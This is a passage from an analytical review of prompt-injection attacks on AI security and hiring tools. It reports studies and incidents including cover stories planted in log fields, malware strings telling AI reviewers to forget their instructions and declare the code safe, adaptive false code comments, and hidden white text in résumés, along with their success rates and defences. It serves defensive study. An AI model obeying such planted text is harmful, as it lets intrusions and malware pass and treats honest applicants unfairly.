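All of Pandey and Bhujang's attacks were meant to make an intrusion look harmless, while one of the four goals in the later study was to make harmless activity look like an attack. Models often make this second mistake without being attacked. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models genuine log extracts with no planted text. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless extracts as malicious, and GPT-5 flagged 12.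 Any test of an attack meant to cause false alarms should therefore compare the results with the false alarms the model raises without the attack.

The choice of model can matter more than any of this. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), the rate at which agents executed commands found in logs ranged from 0% for one model to 86.2% for another.

An attack's success also depends on the prompt, including how much other text it contains. Pandey and Bhujang's model processed entries one at a time, so an attacker could not split text across entries. In *The blind sentinel*, a single planted entry succeeded in 60.4% of runs when the summariser was given 10 entries and in none when it was given 50, although the search returned the planted entry every time. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against relying on a large number of entries for protection, because analysts investigating an incident narrow their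 searches to a few relevant ones. Its attacker had yet another goal, to get a contact address into the summary.

No one can tell from the headline figures how much each difference contributes. A company choosing a log assistant would learn more from testing its own model on its own prompts, with and without planted text, than from either average.

### What a model from 2024 can show

GPT-4o-mini was nearly two years old when Pandey and Bhujang published. Their results show that the weakness exists, and that a reasonable defence can make one attack more successful while making others less so. They don't show how often the attacks would succeed against a current model, and even the ranking of the attacks may not carry over. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, calibrated to earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time against undefended labels, but none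 succeeded against the real model.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested two newer models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, on alerts from a simulated company network. Adding fixed text that resembled a command made flash-lite close the alert for one additional attack, but did not make Gemini 4 close any more. This agrees with the earlier finding on overrides and suggests that an intruder gains little from simply ordering a recent model to ignore an attack.

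Canale then had another language model write text for the fields that an intruder controls. Its only feedback was whether the triage model had closed the alert, and it could try again. The successful attempts were plausible cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance, and contained no commands. With no planted text, Flash-lite had closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks. Cover stories got it to close 22% of the rest at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 without planted text. It closed 17% of the rest at the first attempt and no more in the next three.

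The sample is small, with the 17% representing four attacks out of 24. The results for first attempts are more realistic than the 56%, because a real intruder seldom learns what happened to an alert. But the kind of attack matters more here than the rate. A cover story is data injection, so marking the fields as untrusted data doesn't stop it, and somebody has to check whether the maintenance really took place.

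### Missed intrusions in 10,000 alerts

The number of intrusions a security centre misses depends partly on how well its triage works without manipulation. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs of triage agent, without manipulation, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents often searched for further evidence, found none, and closed the alert for that reason. A sixth design, in which one agent challenges the proposed decision and another judges the dispute, missed 3.1%. Nearly all the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website, so the rates may differ for less conspicuous kinds of intrusion.

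To see what planted text would add, suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts and 100 of them are real intrusions, with one alert each. Nobody re-examines a closed alert. Let *b* be the share of intrusions that the model misses with no manipulation, *a* the share of intruders who plant text, and *s* the share of otherwise successful detections that the text reverses. Then:

missed intrusions = 100 × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *a* × *s*]

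The table uses rounded values of *b*, 40% for the best common design and 3% for the sixth one. The values of *s* are 17% for Gemini 4 facing a first cover story and 68% for gpt-4o-mini facing a persona attack with no defence. The rates come from different models and tests, so the results illustrate how the quantities interact and are not a forecast.

| Intruders who plant text | Success of the text | Missed, weaker triage | Missed, stronger triage |
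|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 3 |
| One in ten | 17% | 41 | 5 |
| One in ten | 68% | 44 | 10 |
| All | 17% | 50 | 19 |
| All | 68% | 81 | 69 |

With weaker triage, ordinary errors cause most missed intrusions unless planted text is both common and effective, so the centre would do better to fix its triage first. With stronger triage, a modest attack used by every intruder raises missed intrusions from 3 to 19, making manipulation the main problem.

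Successful attacks would shorten the analysts' queue, which a manager could easily take for an improvement. The results of Tsegai and colleagues imply that their sixth design wrongly passed on about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, the 9,900 harmless alerts here would produce about 116 false alarms, alongside 97 real intrusions. If all intruders then planted text that worked 68% of the time, analysts would see the same false alarms but only 31 of those intrusions, and their queue would shrink from 213 alerts to 147.

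### Taking decisions away from the model

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that each intrusion produces only one alert. An intruder who moves through a network usually leaves traces in several logs and can't write a cover story into all of them. Canale built a system that uses this by linking alerts about the same people, devices and programs. A fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts to analysts whatever the model concludes, and the model may close the others only if its stated confidence is high.

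In three simulated networks, the system's detectors found 127 of 209 attacks and missed the other 82 before any model was involved. Of the 127, 102 went to analysts under the policy, and the other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which lost none of them. In seven attacks, Canale also planted cover stories in every field available to the intruder. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but each attack had another alert that the intruder could not influence. On three new networks, Gemini 4 lost four attacks.

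Another option is to keep most of the log away from the model. In the system built by Luo and colleagues, the model writes a short program to search the log, and an ordinary computer runs it. On complex questions, such as which users logged in from two addresses within a minute, the system's average error rate was 10%, compared with 34% for scripts of the kind an analyst would write in a hurry. The program treats an intruder's sentence only as a string of characters to match or count. However, the model still sees a small sample of log lines to learn their format, and that sample could include an intruder's text.

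## Malicious code that tells its reviewer it is safe

Someone who submits a program writes all of it, whereas an intruder controls only a few fields of a log entry. The program can include text that has no effect on what it does, such as comments and strings (stored text) that no instruction uses. A language model that reviews the code reads this text too.

Organisations use models to scan programs for malware, which is code written to do harm, and to review programs, including those written in good faith, for vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. In both kinds of review, the model has an advantage over a log assistant because the file contains the code that will run. The model can check a comment against that code, unless the comment is about something outside the file.

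### Attempts found in the wild

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded malware called Skynet to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the code instructing any AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the sample to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. Skynet seemed half finished, as it printed the files it collected to the screen instead of sending them out, and Check Point Research thought it might be an experiment. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said in Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025) that manipulating models had also created "larger issues with accuracy and bias".

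The package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, published on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, was malware that imitated a popular tool for checking code. When installed, it copied the machine's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. Koi Security found that version 1.2.1 also contained a string the program never used, with an instruction to the reader to forget everything it knew and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested.

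An automated analysis project flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but vulnerability databases did not flag the later versions and npm removed none of them. The package had 18,988 downloads by December 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities* now lists it as a "security holding package", which suggests npm has since taken it down. Koi Security doesn't know whether the string ever fooled a scanner. The package stayed available for nearly two years because nobody acted on the first warning, so the downloads are not evidence that the string worked.

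In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026) found a more elaborate attempt on its network, where customers can run small programs called Workers. Its analysts were investigating a surge of Workers that relayed internet traffic. One of these Workers contained thousands of lines of repeated notices, in several languages, telling AI code reviewers that the script was a legitimate private project and did nothing harmful.

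Skynet's string is instruction injection. The notices address the model directly but contain no command, so they are data injection. The npm string combines the two.

### 100 malicious scripts and seven models

Cloudflare then tested how well such notices work on 100 scripts it had confirmed to be malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for relaying traffic. It inserted between 1 and 1,000 false safety notices at random points in each script and asked seven unnamed models for a verdict, making a total of 18,400 calls. Three of the models were frontier models, the most capable available, and four were faster and cheaper.

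| Model | Detected, no notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while the rates of the three frontier models stayed the same or rose slightly. The average across all seven models barely changed, falling from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models detected more scripts than with none. Cloudflare concludes that so much repetition is itself a sign of fraud.

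The first cheaper model's 90% detection rate may not reflect skill. Thirty-three of the scripts were larger than 3 MB, and the models together detected few of these. To reach 90%, this model must have flagged roughly 23 of them, although it could read at most 376 KB of each, less than any other model. It may have tended to flag files it couldn't read in full, and the notices may have made it less likely to do so. The test included no harmless scripts, so it couldn't show whether a model flags too much.

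### File size and the share of comments

Cloudflare treats the notices' share of the file as more important than their number. Across all models, detection was 67.3% without notices. It fell to 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, rose to 77.0% between 1% and 10%, and reached about 98% or more above 25%. There is no figure for 10% to 25%. Cloudflare calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone", where a notice is too inconspicuous to arouse suspicion but still influences the verdict.

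However, these groups contain different scripts. If each notice takes up 200 bytes, twenty of them add 4 KB, which is 17% of the resulting file for a 20 KB script but only 0.1% for a 3 MB one. A small script leaves the under-1% group after one notice, while a very large one stays in it even with more than a hundred. The group therefore probably contains mostly results for large scripts, which the models found hard anyway.

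| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected, no notices | One notice | 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

For the 64 scripts of 100 KB or more, the detection rate with no notices at all was:

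(18 × 100.0 + 3 × 70.8 + 10 × 70.0 + 33 × 17.6) ÷ 64 = 3,293.2 ÷ 64 ≈ 51%

A group made up mostly of these scripts could score about 53% even if the notices had no effect, so the fall from 67.3% to 53.3% may be due largely to file size.

The size figures allow a fairer comparison because every column covers the same 100 scripts. Weighted by the number of scripts, detection was 66.8% with no notices and 66.9% with twenty. For the 64 larger scripts, it fell from 51% to 49%. The fall of about five points for scripts over 3 MB may be real, but is much smaller than 14 points.

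File size also explains much of the high detection rate when notices make up more than 25% of the file. At 200 bytes each, even 1,000 notices reach a quarter of the file only if the original script was 600 KB or smaller. The models already detected 96% of scripts under 500 KB that contained no notices.

A matched comparison would compare each model's verdicts on the same script with and without notices, and report the differences separately for small and large files. Each script would also need a version with the same amount of ordinary commentary, to separate the effect of the false claim from that of the extra text. Repeated runs would show how often a model changes its verdict by chance. Cloudflare already has many of the necessary results, since it ran every version of every script. Cloudflare would also have to explain why it counts 789 valid verdicts on the unmodified scripts, when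 seven models judging 100 scripts once would give only 700.

### Malicious code lost in bulk

File size helped attackers evade detection more than any notice did. Even without any attempt to persuade them, the models detected only 17.6% of the scripts over 3 MB. Many of the largest scripts had a few malicious lines inside a large, legitimate library of shared code, such as React, which developers use to build web pages.

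Part of the reason is that some scripts did not fit in the context window. The scripts were as large as 6.3 MB, while the models' limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so the researchers had to shorten 47 scripts, and the models could not detect any malicious code that was cut. But models also missed malicious code that did fit, including code that sent stolen data out through the messaging service Telegram. Cloudflare attributes this to dilution, in which harmless code draws the model's attention away from the few lines that matter. Its figures do not separate the two causes, so it is unclear how much a larger context window would help.

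Attackers have also tried padding files without using a library. ESET's *GuardBreaker* mentions an npm package whose main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the context window before the model reached the malicious part. A simple program can detect this repetition. Bundled libraries are harder to deal with because honest developers ship them too, so a scanner that flagged every large file would raise many false alarms. Cloudflare recommends separating a script's own code from the framework code around it, so that the model receives mainly the code its author wrote. Ordinary software could identify an unmodified library by matching it against the published copy.

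### Answers that software cannot use

When a script contained 1,000 notices, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict in the required format. A person would notice this at once, but an automated pipeline that blocks a script only when it receives the word "malicious" would let the script run.

Cloudflare gives no rate for these failures and left malformed answers out of its figures on the share of notices. Leaving them out can make a model look safer than it is. If a model judges 100 malicious scripts, gives 20 unusable answers and correctly flags 78 of the other 80, its detection rate among valid answers is about 98%, but the pipeline blocks only 78 scripts. As Cohen advises for refusals, the software should treat an unusable answer as a missing result.

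Attackers are still trying to stop AI reviewers from reaching any verdict. In September 2026, ESET described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon, the same trick as in the Shai-Hulud worm. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system.

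### Suspicion that depends on language

Cloudflare also wrote the notices in Estonian, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. In tests with 1,000 notices per script, the third cheaper model flagged 68% of scripts with English notices, 79% with Arabic and 82% with Russian. The first frontier model flagged 76% with English notices and 83% with each of the other languages. The second cheaper model flagged the most scripts with English notices, at 91%, compared with 84% to 89% for the other languages.

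The malicious code was the same each time, so a consistent difference between languages is a bias. Cloudflare says that the second frontier model is biased against Chinese and Arabic, but the model flagged 69% of the Chinese scripts, 67% of the Arabic ones and 68% of the English ones. With 100 scripts, a percentage point is about one script, so differences this small are probably due to chance. The 14-point difference for Russian is less likely to be chance. An average over the seven models would hide most of it, because the averages for the five languages range only from 73% to 78%.

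Every script in this experiment was malicious, so extra suspicion counted as better detection. In ordinary use, it could cause more false alarms for honest programmers who write their comments in Russian. Testing that would require harmless scripts with ordinary comments translated into each language. The bias can occur without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it by choosing a language that makes the model less suspicious.

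### False comments about genuine flaws

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether models could find vulnerabilities, rather than detect malware. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, most 15 to 60 lines long and each with one known flaw. He prepared versions with different comments, some of which falsely claimed that a security team had approved the code or that another system made it safe. Eight models made 9,366 evaluations in the main experiment.

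The table compares what the model found in each program without comments and with the false comments. A flaw counts as lost if the model found it only without the comments, and as gained if the model found it only with them.

| Model | Detected, no comments | Detected, false comments | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
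| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Losses did not clearly outnumber gains for any model, as they would if false comments hid flaws. For every model, a split at least as uneven would arise by chance more than 21% of the time. The models' ordinary weaknesses mattered far more, particularly for the three open models at the bottom of the table, which missed 28% to 47% of the flaws with no comments.

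Thornton noticed that the problem with the Cloudflare figures also affected his own. Three kinds of more sophisticated false comment seemed to improve detection by up to 11 points, but he had tested them on only 30 of the programs. These were easier to detect, with a 98.0% detection rate before he added any comments. When he compared the same 30 programs with and without the comments, the effect almost disappeared.

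He suggests that models resist false comments in this task because they can check the code itself, whereas more subjective judgements are easier to sway. It also helps that the programs are short, which makes flaws easier to find. All 100 are synthetic and have the same author, so they may be tidier than real software. He ran each test once, and even five losses with no gains would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the study could have missed a small effect. He also wrote the comments in advance and never revised them after seeing a model's answer.

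### An attacker who can try again

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) use a model to attack vulnerability detectors with false comments. The model writes a working C or C++ function with a deliberate flaw that can crash the program by using a pointer that points to nothing. The model submits the function to a detector, reads the detector's explanation, and writes a comment with a false claim aimed at the assumption behind the verdict. If the verdict doesn't change, it revises the comment up to five times in each of ten styles.

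The researchers tested four detectors on 125 functions derived from real flaws that have since been repaired. They counted only flaws that the detector had found before the attack. As a baseline, they used one fixed comment claiming that the reference was safe.

| Detector and its model | Fooled by the fixed comment | Fooled by the adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, with a warning about comments in the prompt |
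|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (Qwen3, 4B) | 10.5% | 97.4% | 93.9% |
| VulnLLM-R (Qwen2.5, 7B) | 6.3% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Vul-RAG (GPT-4o-mini) | 2.6% | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| VulTrial (GPT-4o) | 17.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

The fixed comment mostly failed, as Thornton's did. The adaptive comments worked because they usually attributed the code's safety to something the detector had no access to, such as a guarantee in another file or the result of an earlier analysis. The detectors had correctly identified the flaw but then accepted the comment's explanation of why the code was safe. In VulTrial, several copies of the model debate the code, and one is assigned to defend it. That copy sometimes won the debate with the false comment as its main argument.

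The table exaggerates how persuasive each comment is, because the attacker gets up to 60 attempts and needs only one success, while the fixed comment gets one attempt. A fairer comparison is between the fixed comment, which fooled the detectors about 9% of the time overall, and the first attempt at a short note written for the particular detector, which did so 32% of the time. Tailoring clearly helps, and the rest of the difference in the table comes from repeated attempts and a choice of styles.

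The attacker also needs to query the detector many times and read its reasoning, which is easy with a detector that anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its scanner private and returns only a verdict reveals much less. The detectors run on small or older models, the most capable being GPT-4o from 2024, whereas Thornton tested several much stronger ones. It is unclear whether an attacker with 60 attempts could fool those stronger models as often.

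### Removing comments or adding evidence

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model sees the code, but its own results give this mixed support. Removing twenty notices from each script would have restored the first cheaper model's detection rate to 90%, but would have made almost no difference on average. Removing 1,000 would have cut the second cheaper model's detection rate from 91% to 65%, because the notices led it to flag the scripts. A scanner can avoid this loss by searching for such notices first and recording them as a warning sign. Removing comments also leaves strings in place, which is where both Skynet and the npm package carried their messages.

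Thornton advises against stripping comments because it hurts weaker models by removing helpful context, but the evidence for this is thin. On code with false comments, stripping them lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93.0% to 89.0% and Sonar Pro's from 92.0% to 91.0%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 94.0% to 96.9% and GPT-5.2's from 91.9% to 95.9%. DeepSeek also scored 89.0% on uncommented code, so stripping only undid a gain that may have been chance. Sonar Pro had the highest score on uncommented code, so it was not a weak model.

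One compromise is to remove only some comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had a separate model delete any comment whose claim it could not verify from the code, and fewer than 3% of the attacks then succeeded. However, they tested this filter only on the final comment in each style and did not let the attacker revise the comments to get past it, so this figure is not comparable with those in the table. Telling the detector to distrust comments helped little for three of the four systems. Some detectors acknowledged the warning and later repeated the false claim as fact.

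Thornton got the best result by giving each model the findings of a static-analysis tool, which checks code against fixed rules without running it, and asking the model to confirm or reject them. This brought average detection to 96.9%, compared with about 92.5% with no defence. Running each model twice, with and without comments, and accepting a flaw found in either run reached 96.1% but doubled the number of runs.

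These conditions favoured static analysis, because Thornton had checked in advance that such tools could detect every flaw in his test. They would help less with flaws they can't find. He did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how often a model would agree with a mistaken hint. Some of the improvement may also come from the choice of programs, because the defended runs covered several kinds of false comment, and he had applied three of them only to the 30 easier programs.

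Whatever these figures show, static analysis has the advantage that a claim that code is safe doesn't change the result of a fixed rule. SC Media reports that the researchers at Socket who examined the infected Python packages agreed. They found that conventional checks, such as pattern matching and rules about a program's behaviour, still worked on the packages, and they judged the planted text a practical trick only against "naïve LLM-first triage systems".

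## Résumés with hidden text

A model that screens job applicants can rarely check a résumé's claims the way a model that reviews code can check a comment against the program, because the applicant wrote the whole résumé and the model usually has nothing else to go on. If the résumé claims ten years of Python, nothing else in the file confirms or contradicts it. A recruiter might notice something odd, but some applicants now add text that a recruiter can't see.

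### One file, two texts

A PDF is essentially a list of drawing instructions that give each run of characters a font, size, colour and position. A viewer follows these instructions to draw the page the recruiter reads. A parser (the program that extracts the text) passes on the characters without their appearance, as with Elliott's court filing.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, describe four ways to hide text that a parser can still extract from a résumé. An applicant can match the text to the background colour, shrink it to a point or less, place it off the page or behind another object, or put it in a PDF layer that the viewer doesn't display. Ordinary PDF editors can do all of this. *ResumeShield* (2026) treats all such techniques as ways to make an applicant's text reach the model as if it were an instruction.

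Some screening systems give a model the parsed text and the job description and ask for a score, a verdict such as "strong match", or a ranking of the applicants. Many first sort the text into fields for skills, experience and education, then apply a filter that compares these with the job's requirements by keyword or fixed rule. Suppose a job requires five skills, the filter passes anyone with four, and an applicant's visible résumé mentions two of them. If the applicant adds the other three in white text, the filter counts five and the résumé passes.

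A command may work less well in a system that extracts fields from a résumé. "Hire me" is not a skill, a job or a degree, so the software will probably discard it. But an attacker could also target the extraction step. Akdemir and Levy (2025), of the job site Indeed, studied injections that change what a model extracts from a résumé.

### What applicants hide

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications, and went back to July 2019. The researchers' detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

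Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no command (90.5% in the matching data and 95.7% in the tracking data). Most often, the applicant had hidden a list of skills. Others hid descriptions of past jobs, a certificate, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. These shares imply that about 140 résumés in the whole collection contained a command, or 7 in 10,000.

Hidden keywords in résumés are older than language models. Zhang and colleagues found them in résumés from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. The same text becomes data injection if a model reads it, but its presence doesn't show that the applicant intended it for a model.

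In a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed injections, the general-purpose detectors PromptArmor and PromptGuard found only 7 and 5 of those 100, respectively. Both look mainly for commands, and a hidden list of programming languages looks the same as an ordinary one. A third detector, DataSentinel, found 87 but also flagged almost every résumé without an injection.

### Two detectors that look at the page

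Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for text a person couldn't see, regardless of its content. The Hybrid Cascade Detector begins with four visual rules. It flags text smaller than 4 points, and text whose colour is within 15 units of the background (black and white are about 442 units apart). It also renders each piece of text as an image and flags it if the image is almost uniform, or if fewer than 1.5% of the pixels differ from the background. About 2% of résumés break a rule. A language model is then given only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark.

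The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives a model images of the pages and all the extracted text. The model looks for extracted text that isn't visible in the images and judges whether somebody hid it on purpose. This takes about 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 US cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and 0.01 cents for the cascade.

Both detectors used GPT-5, and both produced a result for 62,029 résumés. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

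| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From this they estimated each detector's precision, the share of flagged résumés that really contain an injection:

cascade: (517 × 100% + 276 × 60%) ÷ 793 = 682.6 ÷ 793 ≈ 86.1%

page comparison: (517 + 41) ÷ 602 = 558 ÷ 602 ≈ 92.7%

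Design elements, such as decorative text in the background colour, caused most of the cascade's false alarms. The page comparison more often failed because the model reported visible text as hidden.

Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper cascade for the full collection and call its 1% a conservative lower bound. That isn't quite right, because at 86.1% precision about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés would be false alarms, leaving 0.9%. Missed injections would raise the share, but the hand check gives little indication of how many there are. It found none in 100 résumés, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged would contain about 1,800 injections, more than twice as many as the detectors found. About 1% is a reasonable estimate of what this method can detect, but the real share could be a good deal higher.

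### More hidden text, but a smaller share

In the tracking data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching data, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the share rose because of publicity about prompt injection and fell because applicants feared being caught, but they have no direct evidence for either explanation.

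Kingery (2026) reports in Duke University's announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This is compatible with a falling share only if hireEZ was handling roughly ten times as many résumés by the end (7 × 1.5 ÷ 1.0 = 10.5). Recruiters have more hidden text to deal with, even though individual applicants became less likely to use it.

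The two collections gave similar rates, but both came from the same vendor and were searched with the same detector, so they could share a bias. Some of the breakdowns by group are also based on very few flagged résumés. For example, applicants with a PhD had the lowest rate of any education level, but that figure is based on 12 flagged résumés.

Other estimates are much higher. The Interview Guys' *41% of Job Seekers Are Hiding Secret Text in Their Resumes* cites the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, which reportedly finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. The 41% in the title comes from a survey of job seekers about their own behaviour. Both figures are second-hand, and respondents may not all mean the same thing by a hidden prompt.

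### Whether it gets anyone an interview

The hireEZ study doesn't show whether hidden text works. Its résumés had no record of who was interviewed or hired, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems because this could have harmed real applicants. According to Kingery, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

The study shows only that applicants try hidden text, but others have cited it as evidence that the text has an effect. The law firm Mintz (2026) says that applicants who would once have been screened out are "getting pushed right through", and cites the study as proof that the problem isn't hypothetical. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes a man who hid a command in his résumé and reported getting an interview in less than 24 hours. The blog rightly adds that nobody knows whether the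 command was the reason.

In laboratory tests for *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models rate 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden content to the profile and counted a success whenever the rating went up. The table gives the results for four small open models.

| Model | Command | Keywords | Invented experience | False notice that the job requirements had changed |
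|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 8B | 29.9% | 18.5% | 38.0% | 52.9% |

Keywords, the kind of hidden text that real applicants favour, worked least well on all four models. They might work better against a keyword filter, which this experiment didn't include. Invented experience worked better than a plain command every time. The false notices worked best, but they also included commands to rate the applicant highly, so the experiment doesn't show how well a false claim works alone.

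Averaged over all the attacks, GPT-5 Mini raised its rating 95% of the time when set to minimal reasoning, but only 21% of the time when set to high.

These rates don't carry over directly to real PDFs. Mu and colleagues left in markup and labels that identified some of the planted text as hidden, and a PDF parser would normally remove such clues. They also didn't subtract the cases in which a model would have rated the same unaltered profile higher on a second reading.

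### Ten applicants for one job

Employers can interview only a few people, so they often need a ranking more than a rating. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added to a résumé either a descriptive sentence, which called the applicant exceptionally well qualified, or an instructive sentence, which told the model to rank the applicant first whatever the résumé said. Neither sentence added any skill or experience.

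The rank gain is the number of places that a résumé climbs:

rank gain = rank without the sentence − rank with the sentence

A résumé that moves from seventh to second has a rank gain of 5. The success rate is the share of trials with a rank gain above zero. In the first experiment, all ten applicants had five years of experience, the minimum for the job, and only one résumé at a time contained the sentence.

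| Model | Sentence | Average rank gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 4.16 | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 4.09 | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.64 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 2.36 | 59.7% |

The average place among ten is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to this with either sentence, which means that the résumé with the boast finished first in most trials. GPT-4o-mini largely ignored the boast but often obeyed the command. (Its two figures for the boast fit together oddly. To average 0.64 places when only 7.4% of trials succeeded, each success would have to be worth at least 8.6 places out of a possible nine, so one of the figures may be wrong.)

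Baxi and colleagues then gave five of the ten applicants ten years of experience and left the other five with five.

| Model | Applicant with the sentence | Rank gain, descriptive | Success, descriptive | Rank gain, instructive | Success, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Stronger | 1.46 | 59.2% | 1.96 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Weaker | 3.04 | 41.0% | 6.50 | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Stronger | 0.11 | 13.6% | 1.03 | 49.0% |
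| GPT-4o-mini | Weaker | −0.04 | 6.8% | 2.64 | 45.6% |

The instructive sentence raised a weaker applicant by an average of 6.5 places under DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.6 under GPT-4o-mini. If DeepSeek-V3.2 would otherwise have ranked the five stronger applicants on top, the weaker ones would have started in eighth place on average. A rise of 6.5 places would put them between first and second, ahead of almost everyone with twice their experience.

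Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality make injection less effective on average. This seems right for the boast, since a weaker applicant gained 3 places out of a possible 7 under DeepSeek-V3.2 and none under GPT-4o-mini. But it doesn't hold for the command under DeepSeek-V3.2, where the stronger applicants gained only 1.96 places because they started third on average and had at most 2 to gain.

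The experiment covered one job and a pool of ten, and the two groups differed only in years of experience. Real applicants differ in many ways at once, so a single sentence could have less or more effect.

### When more applicants add the sentence

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at a time. When applicants were equal, the advantage it gave under DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank steadily as more résumés included it, and almost disappeared once about eight in ten did. The advantage from the instructive sentence declined in the same way under GPT-4o-mini. The researchers call this saturation.

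Part of it is arithmetic, because only one applicant can be first. Suppose ten equal applicants compete, *k* of them add a sentence, and it always works. Those *k* take the top *k* places, which average (*k* + 1) ÷ 2, and everyone's average without the sentence was 5.5. Then:

average gain for those who add it = 5.5 − (*k* + 1) ÷ 2 = (10 − *k*) ÷ 2

average loss for those who don't = *k* ÷ 2

| Applicants who add the sentence | Average gain for each of them | Average loss for each of the others |
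|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

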